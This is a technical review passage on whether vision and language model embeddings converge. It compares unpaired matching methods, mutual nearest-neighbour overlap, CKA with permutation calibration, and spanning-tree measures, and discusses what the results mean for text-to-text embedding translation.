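Comparing similarities within each space can also match images to words without fitting a rotation. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the images in a class and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. They then looked for the matching between the two sets of averages that best preserved the pairwise distances.

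Ten classes have only 3,628,800 possible matchings, few enough to find the best one with certainty. Most vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance, and DINOv2 reached 80% on one set of ten classes and 100% on another. These results are for averages over many images, which remove most of the variation between individual images.

The larger tests are weaker evidence. For each problem size, the researchers used the true pairing to select the classes on which the two models agreed best. With fewer than 40 classes, matching was then often accurate. This shows that well-aligned groups of classes exist, but finding them required knowing the true pairing. The running time also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and even at 100 classes the method could not confirm that it had found the best matching. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) criticises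 the use of such results as evidence of convergence, because they come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic data.

GeoWarP removes some of these restrictions. Schnaus and colleagues used it to fit rotations between individual images and captions from COCO, using images and captions that did not overlap. Over 21 pairs of vision and language models, an average of 15.4% of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one. Chance is 50%, so the rotations captured a real correspondence, but with 40,504 candidates, about 6,200 wrong ones still ranked ahead of the right one. For CLIP, which trained on 400 million image–text pairs, the figure was 0.06%. When the captions came from a different dataset than the images, GeoWarP's figure rose to 23.6%, still below the 50% expected by chance, so the method does not depend entirely on images and captions coming from the same dataset.

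Balestriero and LeCun obtained some exact matches by combining GeoWarP with their own text encoder, trained to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same picture. With this encoder, GeoWarP ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of 1,000 Flickr images, although the figure varied widely between runs. The figure never exceeded 0.3% with CLIP's text encoder or the other text models they tried. However, an image captioning model had written most of the descriptions used to train their encoder, so the encoder had indirectly learned from paired images and text.

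GeoWarP's performance depends strongly on how similar the two models' tables of dot products are. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, this similarity had a rank correlation of −0.82 with the share of wrong candidates ranked ahead of the right one. But computing this similarity requires both models' embeddings of matched inputs, so researchers with only unpaired data cannot yet reliably predict whether a rotation will work.

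## Comparing neighbour lists without a learned map

Fitting a rotation between two models' embeddings can fail even when they have the same geometry, because the search may find the wrong rotation. Researchers can avoid this by comparing neighbour lists, which requires no rotation. They embed the same inputs with both models, list each input's nearest neighbours within each space, and count how many entries the two lists share.

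### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

Suppose models A and B embed the same n inputs. Let N_A(i) be the set of the k inputs closest to input i in A's space, leaving out i itself, and let N_B(i) be the same for B. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| is the number of inputs that appear in both lists. The overlap is 1 if all the lists agree and 0 if none of them share an entry.

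For example, let A place five words on a circle, with cat at 0°, dog at 10°, horse at 25°, car at 70° and bus at 85°. B places them at 90°, 100°, 140°, 150° and 175°. A smaller angle between two words means a higher cosine. With k = 2, the lists are:

| Word | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
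| horse | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 of 2 |
| car | bus, horse | horse, bus | 2 of 2 |
| bus | car, horse | car, horse | 2 of 2 |

At k = 2, the overlap is 0.8. At k = 1 it falls to 0.6, because the nearest neighbour of "car" is "bus" in A and "horse" in B. At k = 4 it is 1 for any two models, since every list contains all the other words. If the two models were unrelated, each entry in A's list would appear in B's with probability k/(n − 1) for n inputs, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.25 at k = 1. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it is about 0.01.

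This comparison does not train a map, so the score cannot simply be the result of training to align the two models' embeddings. It does require known pairs, meaning the researcher must know which embedding in B comes from the same input as a given embedding in A.

Unlike top-1 matching, overlap measures whether the two models agree about which other items are close to a given item. In the example, the overlap is 0.8, but matching the raw vectors finds only one partner in five, the chance rate, because every word in A is closest to B's "cat". Conversely, the earlier model A and its stretched copy C have an overlap of only 2/3 at k = 1, even though a perfect translator exists between them.

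Real models can also do well on one test and less well on the other. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured neighbour-list overlap on photographs and captions from COCO. Vision models paired with separately trained text embedding models had an overlap above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's own image and text embeddings. Yet CLIP is far better at finding the right caption than the rotations that GeoWarP fits between separately trained models.

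### The original test on images and captions

Huh and colleagues used this measure to get their main evidence that vision and language models converge. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, embedded the images with vision models and the captions with language models, and set k to 10. Since nobody knew which layers should correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest overlap.

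Language and vision models overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting web text or the vision model was better. The highest overlap, 0.16, means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours, about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They had first tried another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' complete tables of dot products. If K̄ and L̄ are the tables for A and B after centring the embeddings, then linear CKA is

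CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table read as one long vector. In the earlier three-word example, CKA is 1 between A and its rotated copy B. It is still 0.97 between A and the stretched copy C, even though "dog" has a different nearest neighbour in C than in A.

CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. Huh and colleagues argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. But they chose neighbour overlap after seeing CKA's weak result. Choosing the measure this way can't explain an overlap 16 times the chance level, but it makes the trend with capability somewhat weaker evidence for convergence in general.

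### Correcting for chance and for the choice of layers

Gröger and colleagues point out that CKA can be high for unrelated models. For two unrelated Gaussian clouds of n points, with equal spread in all d dimensions, it averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.50 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096, so wider models can score higher without being more alike. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, which lowers this baseline, but it still varies from model to model. The baseline for overlap between lists of k neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of dimensions.

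Their correction is a permutation test. They keep A's embeddings fixed, shuffle which input goes with which in B, and recompute the score, repeating this a few hundred times. Shuffling preserves each model's own geometry and destroys only the correspondence between the models. With K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

They also take a threshold τ, the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled scores together, and convert the real score s into a calibrated score:

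calibrated = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50.

Choosing the best layer pair inflates the score further. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 layer pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average. This is the same mistake as picking the most responsive brain region and then testing it on the data used to pick it. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all of B's layers at once, recomputing the score for every layer pair and recording the maximum. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation.

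They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of embeddings remain after the best rotation.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
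| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, because models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. They also found that a version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the distances between neighbours did not match across models.

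These correlations describe a trend across models, not how much any two models agree. A drop to 0.45 weakens the evidence that larger models are more alike globally, but models of every size could still have substantial global agreement.

### Larger candidate sets

Koepke and colleagues argue that 1,024 inputs are too few to test fine agreement. In a small set, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large set, they may pick different neighbours that are both sensible. For example, a vision model given a photograph of a car may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

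To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for neighbours in ever larger collections, removing near-duplicates. Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap changed as follows:

| Candidates | Overlap at k = 10 | Overlap at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Most of the remaining matches in the largest sets were near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Pairs of same-modality models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large sets, so a larger set does not necessarily lower the overlap.

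An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million candidates, whereas 0.135 was only 14 times the chance level for 1,024. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800 for the larger set, which would be correct for one million candidates.) Koepke and colleagues reply that a multiple of chance is the wrong measure of convergence, because identical representations would have an overlap of 1 in a set of any size. This seems right for the claim that the models share one representation, but the multiple of chance is the relevant figure for the weaker claim that they are related at all.

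The overlap did not fall when Koepke and colleagues kept k at n/100 as the collection grew. Each list then held the closest 1% of the candidates, or 150,000 items out of 15 million. Two models can agree on such a list by agreeing only on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues use this to reinterpret the Aristotelian hypothesis, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%. In their view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration was also coarse.

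Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale. With k fixed at 10, the tenth neighbour gets closer as the collection grows, so the measure tests ever shorter distances. Their measurements used 256 to 16,384 images and captions from COCO. The last column gives the share of the overlap that remains after this 64-fold increase, calculated from their slopes.

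| Models compared | Slope of log overlap against log set size | Share of overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | −0.57 | 9% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Two training runs of the same language model | −0.01 | 96% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The two papers disagree less on this point than their summaries suggest. Koepke and colleagues also describe overlap at a fixed k as a test that becomes finer as the collection grows, and the table supports their finding that agreement between vision and language models falls much faster at short distances than agreement between models of the same modality. Shi and colleagues add that overlaps from collections of different sizes are comparable only at the same k/n. Their scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other when they held k/n fixed.

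Some proponents of the original hypothesis accept part of this. Schnaus and colleagues, including one of the researchers who proposed it, describe the geometry shared across modalities as mainly coarse, which is why GeoWarP starts from clusters.

### Newer models and better captions

Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would keep getting closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked this on 55 language models, again with 1,024 Wikipedia items. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not follow the earlier trend, and the old trend line predicted their overlaps less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

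*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes the weak trend to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. It was 0.66 with DOCCI, a set of detailed descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

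This reply addresses the trend well but not the collapse in larger sets, because these experiments also used 1,024 items and k = 10. Koepke and colleagues found that with one million candidates, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = n/100.

They also tested whether poor captions explain the remaining gap. They used the language model Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, then compared the models' distances between all pairs of items by rank correlation. Two vision models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82. Longer captions brought vision and language models closer, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when the correlation was still only 51–58% of the best agreement between vision models. With CKA, the figure was higher, at 83–92%, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which embeddings vary most.

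Koepke and colleagues' figures only partly fit their summary that the models agree on coarse structure and disagree on fine structure. When they compared only photographs of the same kind of object, the correlation between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, higher than for the whole collection. Some of the disagreement must therefore concern how distances between items of different kinds compare, not just the details within one kind.

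### When one image has many captions

All these tests assume that each image has exactly one caption, although many captions can fit an image and many images can fit a caption. Huh and colleagues suggested that when observations lose information, the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the models can align, but they left open whether this limit matters in practice.

Suppose a vision model and a language model agree perfectly about 1,000 captions, each with 12 nearly identical images. An image's ten nearest neighbours will all be other images with the same caption, while the caption's ten nearest neighbours will be ten other captions. None of those images belongs to any of those captions, so the overlap is 0 even though the models agree perfectly.

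Koepke and colleagues ran a version of this test with up to 12 generated images per caption or 11 generated captions per image. As they added items on one side, the overlap fell at k = 1, k = 10 and even k = n/100. It still fell when they counted any item from the right source as a match. It stayed stable only with an adapted measure, which merges the items from one source and lets k vary with local density.

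They treat this as a flaw in the measure rather than evidence that the models disagree, so the result weakens the case for convergence only indirectly. The original scores came from data with an artificially neat pairing of images and captions, and the same two models could score much lower on data with a different number of captions per image.

### Agreement on neighbours and agreement on distances

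Gröger and colleagues contrasted local with global agreement, but the measures they compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences.

Minimum spanning trees give a global measure of similarity without comparing the two models' distances directly. A spanning tree connects n inputs with n − 1 links, and the minimum one has the smallest total length. Tree overlap is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. In the five-word example, both trees consist of cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car and car–bus, so the tree overlap is 1, although the neighbour lists differ.

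On the same 204 model pairs, both overlaps remained significant after calibration and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that agreement on which items are related extends to global structure.

They then weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely the two models agree on its length. If D_A and D_B are the two lengths, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, the weight is

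w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here τ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the threshold in the permutation test. The second column of the table shows the formula's value for two lengths that differ by 10%. The last two columns show how much of the unweighted agreement remained.

| Tolerance τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
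| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 6% |

Some of this fall is automatic, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the models' distances for shared neighbours typically differed by 10% to 20%, which is partial agreement. The paper's better evidence is that the increase with model size flattened as the tolerance tightened, for both neighbours and trees. Larger models agreed more on which items are related, but it was much less clear that they agreed more on how far apart those items are.

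Shi and colleagues dispute that the trees show global agreement. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, adding that link would create a loop, and removing the input's longer link in the loop would give a shorter tree. In their measurements, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. The other shared links, which show agreement beyond nearest neighbours, exceeded chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

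A further test found that vision and language models order distances differently, rather than sharing one order and differing only in how they stretch the scale. Such stretching would lower CKA but leave neighbour lists and trees unchanged. Allowing for it explained almost none of the discrepancy that remained after a simple linear adjustment of the distances.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a possible reason in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suppose that an embedding is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each attribute of the input, and that all models use the same attributes but weight them differently. Under this assumption, the dot product of two inputs' embeddings depends mainly on the attributes the inputs share.

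Suppose every input has 20 attributes and each weight lies between 0.8/√20 and 1.2/√20. Two inputs with 15 attributes in common have a dot product of at least 15 × 0.64/20 = 0.48. With three in common, it is at most 3 × 1.44/20, or about 0.22. Every model of this kind therefore puts the first pair closer together than the second, even if the first pair's dot product is 0.5 in one model and 0.9 in another. But two inputs with 14 attributes in common can have a dot product anywhere from 0.45 to 1, so models may disagree about whether an input with 14 or one with 15 is closer. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern, with models agreeing on broad neighbourhoods but disagreeing on the closest few neighbours.

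### Whether the global trend really disappears

Shi and colleagues also question the fall in CKA's correlation with capability. They argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can produce it. For a single pair of layers, they give the average CKA under shuffling as

√(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. Some layers use many more dimensions than others. The threshold for the maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

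Suppose a small language model has a maximum CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger one has a maximum of 0.55, but one of its layers uses many dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.40, so its calibrated score is 0.25. Calibration has reversed the order, even though the layers that produced the two maxima may be no more affected by chance than before.

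Shi and colleagues measured this in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, CKA's trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the highest chance level. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer, and calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less. When Shi and colleagues chose each model's middle or last layer in advance, CKA's trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

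But the maximum can't be the whole explanation. For LLaMA-1, they predicted that the trend would survive calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results also rest on only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance.

The difficulty lies in comparing calibrated scores between models of different sizes. It doesn't invalidate the permutation test as a way to detect whether two models are related at all. Gröger and colleagues say that they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and do not prove anything about convergence itself, so their position allows for the global trend to be real.

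Huh and colleagues cap extreme coordinates before comparing embeddings, because a few very large values can dominate the cosine. Without this cap, the size trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, depends on how researchers treat a few extreme coordinates.

### Which results apply to text-to-text translation

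vec2vec's main experiments translate between models that embed the same texts, so much of this dispute does not concern them directly. The collapse from 0.135 to 0.008, the lost trend in CKA and the weakening of agreement on distances all come from comparing images with captions. The problem of multiple captions does not arise when two models read the same text, because the pairing is then exact.

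The comparisons between language models gave much higher agreement:

- On the Wikipedia captions, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports an overlap of about 0.5 between the language model Qwen3-8B and the text embedding model NV-Embed-v2. The best overlap between Qwen3-8B and a vision model was 0.143.
- Two sizes of OpenLLaMA were among the same-modality pairs whose overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the largest collections used by Koepke and colleagues.
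- Six language models from several families ordered the distances between captions of the same kind of object almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in the same paper.

Some of these models are closely related, though. The two sizes of OpenLLaMA presumably learned from much the same data, and the Pythia models that kept 96% of their overlap differed only in their random seeds. Bangachev and colleagues compared less closely related models, text embedding models and ordinary language models, on single English words. Most of the overlaps at k = 10 were between about 0.1 and 0.35, and overlaps were higher for common words than for rare ones. So agreement between text models also depends on which models and inputs are used. None of these measurements covers the five models in vec2vec's main experiments.

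The corrections also apply to text. Neighbour overlap between two text models should be reported with a chance baseline and the value of k/n, and a researcher who searches through internal layers for a match should correct for that search. vec2vec uses only the models' final embeddings, so layer selection cannot have inflated its results.

The results on images and text help explain why unpaired translation works much worse across modalities. If a vision model and a language model agree on broad categories but not on the closest neighbours, a rotation can bring a photograph near captions of the right kind without matching it to its own caption. GeoWarP's rotations did roughly this on COCO.
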